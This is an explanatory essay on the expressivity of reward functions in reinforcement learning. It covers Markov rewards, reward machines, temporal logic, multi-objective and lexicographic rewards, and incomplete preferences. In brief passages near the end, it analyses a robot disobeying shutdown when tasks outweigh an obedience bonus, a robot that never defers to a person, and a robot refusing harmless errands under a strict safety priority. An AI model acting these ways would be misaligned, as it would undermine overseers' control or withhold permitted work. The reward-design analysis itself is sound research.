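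A reward can convey a set of acceptable policies strictly, by making them all tie for best, or loosely, by making each of them better than every unacceptable one. Suppose the manager will accept any rota except one where Ben does everything. A reward of 1 for each of Ada's shifts and 0 for each of Ben's conveys this loosely, but no reward can convey it strictly. For the acceptable rotas to tie, giving Ben either the early or the late shift instead of Ada must leave the total reward unchanged. Giving him both would then leave it unchanged too, so the unacceptable rota would also tie for best.

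They prove that each of the three definitions allows tasks that no Markov reward expresses. The rota is an example for all three. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it is, and the state is the robot's position. If the robot may start anywhere, you can't tell from its position which way it has been going. And if a Markov reward made always going right and always going up both best from every cell, any mixture of the two would be equally good under that reward, including mixtures that change direction.

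If the robot always starts from one known cell in the middle of the grid, however, a reward can produce the right behaviour. The robot's position then reveals its first move, and the reward can penalise any departure from the row or column of that move. The task remains inexpressible under Abel and colleagues' definition only because they also reject a policy that always goes right along the robot's row but would turn in cells the robot never enters.

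This is the problem of the fruit-picking robot's unused plan for ripe fruit, and it is quite different from the problem with the rota. Bowling and colleagues reply that two policies which differ only in a state the agent never reaches produce the same histories with the same probabilities. If preferences between policies come from preferences between outcomes, the two policies must rank equally, so the reward leaves out no preference over outcomes. That seems right as far as outcomes go. But people do sometimes care about what someone *would* do, and may want a friend who would be loyal in a crisis even if no crisis ever comes.

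The reply doesn't apply to the rota, where the good and bad days are different outcomes that the manager can see.

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment, or reports that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

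Here ρ_π(s,a) is the expected number of times policy π takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. The environment and the policy determine these values, so only the rewards are unknown. Each requirement that one policy be better than another becomes a linear inequality in the rewards. Rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin can then be found by solving a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem. If no positive margin is possible, no reward function expresses the task. This is the case for the rota, because its inequalities contradict one another.

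Even a small environment has many policies. With four states and three actions there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic ones, so a task with two acceptable policies has 79 unacceptable ones. But the program only needs to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. There are at most 16 of these. They are enough because any policy can be improved step by step, changing its action in one state at a time, until it is optimal. If every acceptable policy is better than every neighbour, the optimal policy is acceptable, and each path of improvements from an unacceptable policy to the optimal one passes through a neighbour. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, and so worse than every acceptable policy.

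The method runs in polynomial time if rewards can be any real numbers. If rewards must come from a fixed set of values, finding one that matches a ranking of policies is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known. The reward may also fail if the environment changes. Abel and colleagues describe two environments that differ only in that the effects of two actions, staying and switching, are swapped. For one set of acceptable policies, each environment has a reward attached to states that works, but no single such reward works in both.

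They used the method to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a Markov reward could express. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied these settings one at a time, and under nearly every setting some tasks were inexpressible. More tasks could be expressed in the loose sense than in the strict sense, and fewer could be expressed when there were more acceptable policies or when those policies differed more from one another.

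So inexpressible tasks are not just rare constructions. But a random set of policies is not much like a human goal, so the results don't show what share of people's wants would be inexpressible. The paper warns that the trends may be specific to the environments chosen.

In a second experiment, they designed a reward for a small grid containing a goal and a fire, where the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the robot moves in a safe direction and relies on slipping to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. A suitable reward can therefore work well where one exists, although the designer had to know the acceptable policies first.

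### Adding memory to the state

The simplest fix for the rota is to include in the state who worked early. The late shift then becomes two states, "late, after Ada" and "late, after Ben", and a reward of 1 for changing nurses depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others showed in 2022 how a simple procedure for constructing states resolves this kind of case. The grid robot's state must include its first direction, and a borrower's state must include each outstanding debt.

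The growth in the number of states is a larger problem. The rota needs only one extra state, but remembering one of four directions makes the grid about four times as large, and tracking ten independent promises, each open or closed, multiplies the number of states by 1,024. An agent has to learn what to do in every state, so it helps to record only the facts that matter to the goal.

### Reward machines

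A *reward machine* is a compact way to do this. It is a small automaton with a finite number of states that moves between them when certain events occur and gives a reward for each move. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), a robot on a 12-by-9 grid earns a reward of 1 once it has visited the coffee machine and then the office. The reward machine starts in the state "needs coffee", moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee machine, and then to "done" when it reaches the office. If the robot steps on a forbidden cell, the machine moves to a fourth state, "failed".

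One successful run goes as follows:

| Move | New position | Event | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 6) | None | Needs coffee | – |
| Left | (3, 6) | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Right | (4, 6) | None | Has coffee | 0 |
| Down | (4, 5) | None | Has coffee | 0 |
| Down | (4, 4) | Office | Done | 1 |

The last move earns 1 only because the robot has already fetched coffee, so position alone does not determine the reward. Nor does it determine the right action, since the robot is at (4, 6) twice and has to go left the first time and down the second. The robot, as well as the designer giving the rewards, therefore needs access to a record of whether it has fetched coffee.

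If the robot's state includes both its position and the state of the machine, the reward is Markov again. During the errand there are 108 × 2 = 216 combinations, however long the robot wanders. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use this combined state to prove that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, still converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. Their version also learns faster than ordinary Q-learning because, after each move, it calculates what the reward would have been in every state of the machine and updates its estimates for all of them.

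Their own errand has three stages, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting two offices in order and returning to the start. The early rewards give the robot some guidance, whereas the coffee errand gives no reward until the end. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) stresses the difference between tasks in which the reward marks each advance in what the agent must remember and tasks in which it doesn't. The machine makes both errands Markov, but that alone doesn't make them equally easy to learn.

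To use a reward machine, someone has to write a *labelling function* that detects events such as "at the coffee machine" from the raw state. Krug and Neider object that this takes expert work for each new environment and task. They replace the labels with formulas about the raw state, such as limits on the robot's coordinates. Their learning method starts with a one-state machine and infers a new machine whenever the predicted rewards differ from those received. *RM-VLM* (2026) instead builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language.

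Standard reward machines also give a fixed reward for each move, so they cannot represent noisy rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out. This limitation makes it harder to infer the machine from the rewards an agent receives, but it doesn't prevent the machine from expressing a preference, because only the expected reward affects a policy's value.

Errors in detecting events are more serious. Parac and colleagues handle them by giving the robot probabilities for the reward machine's states. If a detector gives a 65% chance that the robot has just reached the coffee machine, the robot acts on a probability of about 65% that it has coffee. On the coffee errand, their method did as well as a reward machine written by hand, even when the coffee detector was right only 80% of the time. A neural network that had to form its own memory never completed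 the errand reliably. But when the robot had to visit a sequence of places using detectors of the same accuracy, the method performed well for up to three places, began to do worse at four and failed badly at five. The chance of recording a successful run with no detection errors shrinks exponentially with the run's length, so the method has too few error-free examples to learn from.

### Temporal logic

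*Linear temporal logic* describes patterns directly, by adding the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. With ◇ for "eventually" and ∧ for "and", the coffee errand is

$$\Diamond(\text{coffee} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{office})$$

This formula is true of a history if the robot reaches the coffee machine at some point and the office then or later. A policy's score is the probability that the formula is true of the resulting history. Researchers often translate such formulas into automata, as *DeepDFA* (2026) does, and add the automaton's state to the environment's. For such patterns, temporal logic and reward machines are closely related.

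A formula is easier to read than a table of rewards, but it can only be true or false of a run. It can't express a preference for fetching the coffee in four steps over forty unless it includes a deadline, and then all runs that meet the deadline count the same. If nothing is random, every deterministic policy scores either 0 or 1, so no formula can strictly rank three of them, though an ordinary Markov reward often can.

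Temporal logic, however, can express an absolute standard. One example is a promise that someone has to keep every day forever. A policy that breaks it with a probability of one in a million each day will almost certainly break it eventually, so it scores 0, the same as a policy that breaks it today. Discounted rewards can't reproduce this ranking, even with a reward machine. A policy's discounted value changes smoothly with the policy, so one that almost never breaks the promise has almost the same value as one that never does. If all the imperfect policies had the same value, the perfect policy would have to have that value too.

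### Several rewards with limits

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, leaves the state alone and uses several rewards at once. A policy is acceptable if its value on each of them reaches a set minimum. Miura solves the "one of each" problem with two rewards, and the solution carries over to the rota. Each of Ben's shifts earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and Ada's shifts earn nothing. The minimums are 2 and −8, which means that Ben's discounted number of shifts must be between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9 per shift, the rotas compare as follows:

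| Rota | Ben's discounted shifts | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada works every shift | 0 | No |
| Ada early, Ben late | 4.74 | Yes |
| Ben early, Ada late | 5.26 | Yes |
| Ben works every shift | 10 | No |

A single reward with a minimum can't do this, because the fair rotas lie between the unfair ones. Miura proves that several rewards, each with a minimum, can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that no unacceptable policy has the same expected visits as an acceptable one. This condition excludes cases where an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in states they never reach. The method needs at most as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. For two acceptable policies in an environment with four states and three actions, that upper limit is 79.

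However, the limits apply only to expected totals. Suppose the manager tosses a coin before every shift to decide who works. Ben's expected total is 5, well within the limits, but on half of all days one nurse works both shifts. Adding more rewards can't exclude this policy, because its expected visits are the same as those of an even mixture of the two fair rotas. Miura's rewards therefore separate the fixed rotas correctly but don't express the wish that each nurse work one shift a day. Adding a record of who worked the early shift makes it possible to express this wish by rewarding a change of nurses, a reward the coin-tossing policy earns on only half of all days.

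### A counterexample, or a poor choice of state?

One can defend the reward hypothesis by arguing that a state recording only "early" or "late" describes the problem too coarsely. Sutton's claim concerns a number that the agent receives, and whoever supplies that number can remember more than the agent's state contains. The manager can watch the rota and give a reward of 1 for each fair day, so the preference for taking turns can be expressed as a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues allow for this when the goal belongs to a designer, because the histories then consist of the designer's observations, which may include things the agent doesn't see.

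This defence works, but it weakens the hypothesis. If the state may include any memory, it may include the whole history, and then the first four axioms are enough to guarantee a Markov reward, so the fifth no longer excludes anything. Besides, a state normally contains what one needs to predict what will happen next. Who worked early doesn't affect who can work late. It is in the state only because the manager cares about it, so part of the goal has moved from the reward into the state.

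So the rota refutes the claim that a Markov reward can express any goal in terms of whatever state the environment provides, but not Sutton's hypothesis, which makes no such claim. It is more useful to ask how much memory a goal requires. Taking turns and the coffee errand each require remembering one fact. But a manager who wants to reward every moment at which Ada and Ben have worked the same number of shifts, over a period of any length, needs a running count with no upper limit. A reward machine cannot keep such a count because it has finitely many states.

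### No formalism covers all the others

Other preferences are out of reach for different reasons. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying a goal. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determine whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can, in every environment. Five fairly practical formalisms turn out to be incomparable, since each can express a task that the other four cannot:

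| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A preference it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Expected discounted reward, which may depend on recorded progress | Never breaking a promise is best, and all other policies tie |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | A strict order of three policies when nothing is left to chance |
| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step | A preference about early events that leave no lasting difference |
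| Regularised reward | Expected discounted reward, adjusted for how the policy randomises its actions | Taking turns |
| Outer nonlinear reward | Any function of the expected discounted reward | Taking turns, if policies may toss coins |

The last formalism can express wanting some history to have at least a 50% chance of occurring, while being indifferent to any further increase. No assignment of numbers to whole histories can express this, however much memory it uses, because giving that history a higher number than the alternatives would make every increase in its chance an improvement.

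These results conflict with Abel and Ho's table comparing languages for goals, which lists temporal logic and average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. By the standard of Subramani and colleagues, neither is more expressive, because a Markov reward can express some rankings that temporal logic cannot and some that average reward cannot. The entry for temporal logic is correct if it refers to reward machines, the subject of the work that Abel and Ho cite for it. A reward machine can express everything a Markov reward can, since it can ignore the past.

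Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the environment's current state, so in their comparison the agent can't consult the reward machine's memory. They expect many, but not all, of the results to hold for policies that depend on the history. Some of their 17 formalisms, such as a direct ranking of every policy, cover all five in the table, but they suspect none of these formalisms is practical to optimise in general.

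## Priorities, limits and options that cannot be ranked

An autonomous taxi running between an airport and a university has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Bowling and colleagues use this example to introduce a common doubt about the reward hypothesis, that a single number can't adequately represent several goals. Sutton rejects the doubt. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, recall him saying in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

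A single reward number works well if the taxi's owner would give up a little safety for enough speed, at a fixed rate, but it works badly if safety comes strictly first, if a certain amount of something is enough, or if the owner can't rank the options at all.

### Several rewards in one

Suppose the taxi receives one reward for safety and another for speed, and four ways of driving have these values:

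| Policy | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 10 | 1 |
| Drive carefully | 9 | 5 |
| Drive briskly | 6 | 8 |
| Race | 2 | 10 |

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rules that rank all policies by their values on several rewards. They prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, with the same states and discount factor, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. So if no weighted sum produces a rule's ranking, no Markov reward with those states and that discount factor can produce it.

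A policy's value on any reward is a linear function of its expected visits to each state and action. If two policies have the same values for safety and for speed, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also have the same value on the single reward. A policy's value on the single reward therefore depends only on its values for safety and speed. Because all three values are linear in the expected visits, the value on the single reward must be a weighted sum of the other two, apart from a constant that affects no comparison.

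This result closely resembles a theorem about groups that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function, the group as a whole has one too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's version has rewards in place of members. It needs a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and every possible gamble over them, whereas there may be infinitely many histories, and policies produce only some of the gambles over them. The same objection can be raised against both theorems. Critics of adding up welfare say that one person's gain doesn't make up for another's suffering, and the taxi's owner may likewise deny that speed makes up for danger.

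Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four rules that are not weighted sums:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | Order of the four policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By safety, with speed breaking ties | Crawl, careful, brisk, race | The rewards rank all policies alike or in exactly opposite ways, or one of them ranks none |
| Worst case | By the lower of the two values | Brisk, careful, race, crawl | The same value is always the lower one |
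| Thresholds met | By how many minimums a policy reaches, here 8 for safety and 4 for speed | Careful, then a three-way tie | All policies are on the same side of each minimum |
| Constrained | By safety below a limit of 8, and by speed above it | Careful, crawl, brisk, race | All policies are on the same side of the limit, or the rewards rank them alike |

Skalse and Abate overlook a further exception to the worst-case rule, which occurs when the rewards rank all policies alike. For instance, if one value is always twice the other, ranking policies by the lower of the two gives the same order as ranking them by either one.

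Most of these failures depend on policies that choose at random. When only the four ways of driving are compared, counting safety three times gives the constrained order, and other weights give the priority and worst-case orders. Only the three-way tie cannot be produced with weights. But the taxi can also choose at random between the ways of driving, and no weights work for all of those policies at once.

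### What a very large weight achieves

Designers often try to express a priority by giving the more important goal a large weight. If safety counts five times as much as speed, the four policies score 51, 50, 38 and 20, which puts them in the priority order. Crawling scores highest whenever the weight on safety is above 4. It also beats every random mixture of the policies, because a mixture's score is the average of the scores of the policies in it, weighted by their probabilities.

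In any environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on safety can express a strict priority over speed in the weak sense, by making the right policy optimal. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, and one of them is always optimal under a Markov reward. A large enough weight therefore makes the smallest nonzero difference in safety between these policies outweigh the largest difference in speed.

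A weighted sum can't reproduce the whole ranking, because whatever the weight on safety, some pair of policies differs so little in safety that speed decides their order. Suppose the taxi crawls with a probability of 51% and races otherwise. Its value for safety is 6.08, slightly above the 6 for brisk driving, and its value for speed is 5.41. Strict priority ranks this policy above brisk driving, but with a weight of 5 its weighted sum is 35.81, against 38 for brisk driving. A weight of 100 corrects the order. But if the taxi crawls with a probability of 50.01%, its value for safety is 6.0008, and a weight of 100 again puts brisk driving first.

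Few owners would mind this mistake. Choosing the size of the weight is a more practical problem, because it depends on what else the agent can gain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a robot that should always obey an instruction to shut down. Suppose obeying earns a bonus of 25 and each task is worth up to 10. The bonus outweighs two tasks but not three, so a robot with three tasks left can gain more by disobeying. If there is no limit on the number of tasks, no finite bonus is enough. An infinite bonus doesn't help either, because every obedient outcome is then infinitely good and the robot has no reason to do its tasks well. Benavoli and colleagues therefore score obedience and the tasks separately, and let the task score matter only when obedience is tied.

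### Limits

In a *constrained* problem, the agent maximises its value on one reward while keeping its values on others above set minimums. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity.

Suppose the taxi should be as fast as possible with a safety value of at least 8. Careful driving has a safety value of 9. The best policy is to drive carefully with a probability of two thirds and briskly otherwise, which gives exactly 8 for safety and 6 for speed. No weighted sum makes this mixture the only optimal policy. With equal weights, careful driving, brisk driving and every mixture of the two score 14, even though brisk driving breaks the safety limit. With any other weights, this mixture isn't optimal.

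Szepesvári shows that this is a general problem. With the right weights, the best policy within the limit is optimal, but often so are many others that are slower or break the limit. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

Skalse and Abate suggest that a worst-case rule may require the agent to remember which rewards it has collected, so that it can even them out. Szepesvári's analysis implies that random choices can replace this memory as long as only expected values count, because for every policy that uses the past, there is another with the same expected visits that uses only the current state and random choices. For example, choosing between two rewards by coin toss can then be as good as alternating between them.

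Limits on expected values have a stranger consequence, which Szepesvári demonstrates with an agent that starts on the left or on the right. Only its first step counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. Its expected second reward must be at least 0. The best policy for an agent on the left is then as follows:

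| Chance of starting on the left | Best chance of moving right |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 100% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% |

So what the agent should do on the left depends on how likely it was to start on the right, even though it can see that it didn't.

Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this kind violate independence. In their example, an agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice, and the totals are:

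| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent should maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at 0 or above. Let A be a fair coin toss between RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain. A averages 0 on the second reward and B gets −1, so A is better. Now mix each of them equally with RR:

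| Gamble | Expected main reward | Expected second reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Both mixtures are within the limit, and the one containing B has the higher main reward. Adding the same third option to both has reversed the preference, because the surplus from RR offsets the deficit from LL.

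Bowling and colleagues also give an example against continuity, but it treats RR as breaking the limit, which contradicts their table. The example works if LR replaces RR. A is better than a coin toss between LR and RR, and that coin toss is better than LR. The coin toss is within the limit but earns nothing on the main reward. Any chance of LR puts a mixture of A and LR below the limit, so no such mixture is exactly as good as the coin toss.

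A limit on an average is reasonable for a budget, since a firm can spend more on one project if it spends less on another. It is much less suitable for safety, because one passenger's safe ride doesn't compensate another for a crash.

Random choices are also hard to defend to the people they affect, and Szepesvári notes that they raise problems of accountability and explanation. But the best deterministic policy may be far worse than the best random one, and even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard. To show this, Szepesvári imagines a map of N cities and gives a reward of 1 for each departure from home. Among deterministic policies, only those that return home every N steps have a value of 1/(1 − γ^N). Two limits can require exactly this value, so finding a deterministic policy that meets them means finding a round trip that visits every city once, which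 is a classic hard problem. If random policies are allowed, the best policy can be found by solving a linear program.

### Having had enough

Maximisation can represent a desire that stops once it is satisfied, such as thirst. Suppose a hiker wants three glasses of water and no more. A reward of 1 for every glass would misrepresent this preference, because the hiker would then do best by drinking forever. But the preference satisfies the four classical axioms and can have an ordinary utility function, equal to the number of glasses up to a maximum of three.

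The hiker's preferences violate the fifth axiom if the state leaves out how much the hiker has drunk. The hiker prefers water to bread at first and bread to water after three glasses, so what the hiker has already drunk reverses the preference between two futures. Recording the number of glasses drunk, up to three, in the state solves this. Satiable desires are therefore a problem of memory, like the coffee errand. In a living body, the level of thirst can serve as the record.

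The designer still has to avoid the marathon runner's problem. If every fall in thirst earns a reward and a rise brings no penalty, the best plan may be to eat salt to become thirsty and then drink again.

Capping the utility of each history also differs from requiring a minimum average. Compare three glasses for certain with a coin toss between six glasses and none. Both average three glasses, so both meet a required average of at least three. But if utility is capped at three glasses, the certain option is worth 3 and the coin toss only 1.5. A thirsty person would surely prefer the certain option too.

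Vamplew and colleagues make this distinction in general terms. One can apply a rule such as a cap to each run's totals and then average the results, or average the totals first and then apply the rule. An agent that receives a single, already combined reward can only apply the rule before averaging. They add that even this can be awkward. If a total can rise above a threshold and later fall below it, nobody knows until the end of the run whether the agent has met the threshold. The agent then receives no reward until the end, which slows learning, and it needs the running totals in its state.

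The same distinction affects their objection that weighted sums can miss the best compromise. Suppose the taxi can only crawl, race or use a middle policy with a value of 5 for both safety and speed. The middle policy beats crawling only if safety has less than 0.8 times the weight of speed, and it beats racing only if safety has more than 1.67 times the weight of speed, so no weights make it the best of the three. But a coin toss between crawling and racing averages 6 for safety and 5.5 for speed, which is better than the middle policy on both counts. Missing the middle policy therefore doesn't hurt an owner who cares only about averages, but it does hurt a passenger who wants a tolerable ride today.

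Vamplew and colleagues recommend giving the agent the separate rewards along with a function that combines them. An agent that has learned about each reward can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and it can report the trade-offs it made, such as taking a detour that added a few seconds but halved the risk of a collision. They concede that this usually takes more computation, but in their own work on avoiding side effects, finding a safe policy was sometimes much harder with a single reward because someone had to tune the weights.

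A cap doesn't quite capture contentment. If there is a small chance that one of the three glasses was salt water, a fourth raises the hiker's expected utility, and so does every further precaution. So an agent with a capped reward, unlike a contented person, keeps making sure that it has had enough as long as doing so has no downside.

### When priority takes two numbers

Strict priority violates continuity but can satisfy the other three classical axioms. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, one can still compare gambles by expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers. The first number decides, and later ones only break ties. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words by their letters in the same way.

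Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list has to be. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a simple condition under which it has exactly two numbers. Suppose there is a disaster so bad that any gamble with some chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. They call this axiom *Safety First*. If preferences among safe outcomes satisfy all four classical axioms, the utilities are

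$$u(\text{safe outcome } o) = (0,\ u'(o)), \qquad u(\text{disaster}) = (-1,\ 0)$$

where u′ is an ordinary utility function for safe outcomes. Averaged over a gamble, the first number is minus the chance of disaster, and the second is the expected utility with disasters counted as zero. The agent therefore chooses the gamble with the lowest chance of disaster and uses ordinary utility to break ties.

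If preferences about the future also don't depend on the past, the utilities follow a rule like the one in the Markov Reward Theorem. For a step t that neither is a disaster nor ends the task, followed by h,

$$u(t \cdot h) = \big(u_1(h),\ (1 + u_1(h))\,r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u_2(h)\big)$$

Suppose there is no discounting, and a taxi earns a fare of 5 and then starts a journey that has a 10% chance of a crash and otherwise earns 10. The journey alone has a utility of (−0.1, 9), so the fare and journey together have a utility of (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 9) = (−0.1, 13.5). The first fare counts for only 90% of its amount because all crashes are equally bad, whatever the taxi earned beforehand.

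In Shakerinava and colleagues' illustration, an agent has four steps, and each dangerous state carries a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting state, the agent gives up high rewards on the right to take a safer route on the left. From another, both routes are equally dangerous, so it takes the one on the right for the higher rewards.

They prove that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, just like a problem with one reward. In Szepesvári's left-right example, if the second reward has strict priority, an agent on the left should always stay there, because staying earns 0 and moving earns −1. The probability that it started on the right no longer matters, as it did under a limit. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this result to independence, which strict priority satisfies but limits violate.

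Their proof assumes that all multipliers are below 1, but the safety number in the rule above has a multiplier of exactly 1. The conclusion still holds if the other multipliers are below 1. In each state, the agent can first rule out every action that lowers its best achievable chance of staying safe, then maximise reward using the remaining actions. Whichever of these it chooses, its chance of staying safe remains as high as possible.

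Strict priority also differs from a limit when some risk is unavoidable. If a path around a dangerous area exists, a limit of zero risk and a strict priority both select it. If every path carries some risk, no path satisfies the limit, but strict priority still selects the safest.

The drawback of giving safety strict priority is that almost nothing else ever matters. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" strictly first might refuse to fetch coffee by car. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goods nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice. The agent could ignore very small differences in safety, but then a series of changes, each slightly less safe and much faster, would lead from crawling to racing, with every change counted as an improvement. Measuring the permitted loss of safety from the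 safest policy avoids this, but it turns the priority back into a limit. Strict priority therefore seems best suited to things an agent can fully control, such as obeying a clear instruction.

### Equal or incomparable

Someone has two job offers, one in Lisbon by the sea and one in Oslo near their family, and prefers neither. They may find the offers equally good, or the offers may be *incomparable* for them, meaning they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good.

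The *small-improvement test* distinguishes these cases by making one offer slightly better, for example by adding 100 euros a year to the Lisbon salary. If the original offers were equally good, the improved Lisbon offer must be better than Oslo, because it is better than the original Lisbon offer. Many people would still have no preference, so for them the original offers were not equally good.

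Perhaps they can't detect small differences. Benavoli and colleagues treat this as a separate phenomenon, in which a person has one utility function but can't distinguish options whose utilities are too close. A second improvement can separate the two explanations. If each improvement is large enough for the person to notice, the two together are more than twice the smallest noticeable difference, so the original Lisbon offer and the twice-improved one can't both be too close to Oslo to distinguish. Someone who still can't rank either offer against Oslo has some other reason, though it may only be that they don't know which life would suit them.

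The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that things can be compared only in some respect. A stick may be greater than a billiard ball in length or mass, but it isn't simply greater. Chang also holds that options which fail the small-improvement test may still be comparable, because they may be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites Chang's discussion for the idea that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. The paper concludes that a reward can encode only goals that rule out both possibilities. Chang's own view is that options in a hard choice may be on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because completeness rules out parity as well as incomparability. But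 completeness doesn't rule out goods without a common measure. An owner who puts safety strictly first can rank every pair of policies without any exchange rate between safety and speed, so ruling out such goods also requires continuity.

### Several utility functions that must agree

Abel and colleagues also mention that the mathematician Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of people. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), Aumann held that it violates people's rationality to force them to decide when they can't.

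Without completeness, one can represent a preference by a set U of utility functions that must all agree:

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B) \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

Juan Dubra and colleagues proved in 2004 that such a set exists for preferences that satisfy the other classical axioms, given a suitable form of continuity. For the job offers, two utility functions are enough, one that gives more importance to surroundings and one that gives more importance to family:

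| Offer | First utility | Second utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Improved Lisbon | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| Oslo | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Both functions rank the improved Lisbon offer above the original, but they disagree about Oslo, with or without the extra money.

No single reward can express this preference, because a reward ranks every pair of options. The sum of the two utilities matches the one preference the person has, but it also ranks the original offers as equal and the improved Lisbon offer above Oslo, and the person makes neither judgement. Maximising the sum still never leads to an option that both utility functions rank below another, so a single reward can select an acceptable option even though it misrepresents the person's reasons for accepting it.

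### The money pump

Incomplete preferences seem to leave people open to exploitation. Someone with the improved Lisbon offer doesn't prefer it to Oslo, so they may agree to swap it for Oslo. They don't prefer Oslo to the original Lisbon offer either, so they may agree to swap again. They then have the same Lisbon job they started with, for 100 euros a year less. This is a *money pump*, like the cycle of swaps that exploits someone with intransitive preferences.

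The usual reply is that nothing forces the person to make the second exchange. Someone with intransitive preferences wants each swap, but someone with incomplete preferences merely has no objection to it. They can therefore follow a rule of refusing any option worse than one they have already given up, which blocks the money pump without requiring them to rank Lisbon against Oslo.

However, the rule makes choices depend on the past. A person who has the Oslo job may accept the original Lisbon offer if they never had the better one, but must refuse it if they did. Anyone who thinks only the future should matter will find this odd, and an agent that follows the rule has to record the offers it has rejected.

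Another rule is to keep what one has unless every utility function favours the exchange. This requires no memory, but it can miss improvements. Suppose one swap adds 3 to the first utility and takes 1 from the second, while another takes 1 from the first and adds 3 to the second. Together they add 2 to both, but the rule rejects each swap when it is offered separately. The money pump therefore shows that acting well on incomplete preferences takes planning or memory, not that such preferences are irrational.

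### Forced choices

Researchers who collect preferences to train AI systems usually require people to choose one of two options. Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens when the options are incomparable. They assume that a person under pressure combines their utility functions with weights that vary slightly from one occasion to the next.

In the job example, suppose the weight on the first utility averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person then chooses the improved Lisbon offer over Oslo about 57% of the time, but over the original Lisbon offer every time. The average difference in utility is 0.1 in both cases. A standard model with one utility function and a constant amount of random error can't reproduce both results, because it predicts the same frequency whenever the difference is the same.

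An observer who assumes complete preferences will see this person as error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that can either act on its own or let the person decide. They prove that if the robot is certain of the person's utility function and attributes their changing choices to error, letting them decide can only make the expected outcome worse, so the robot always acts alone. They also prove that if the person may answer that the options are incomparable, and is otherwise rational, deferring to them is never worse than acting alone. The first result depends on the robot's certainty as much as on the forced choices, so it doesn't show that every system trained on forced choices will avoid supervision.

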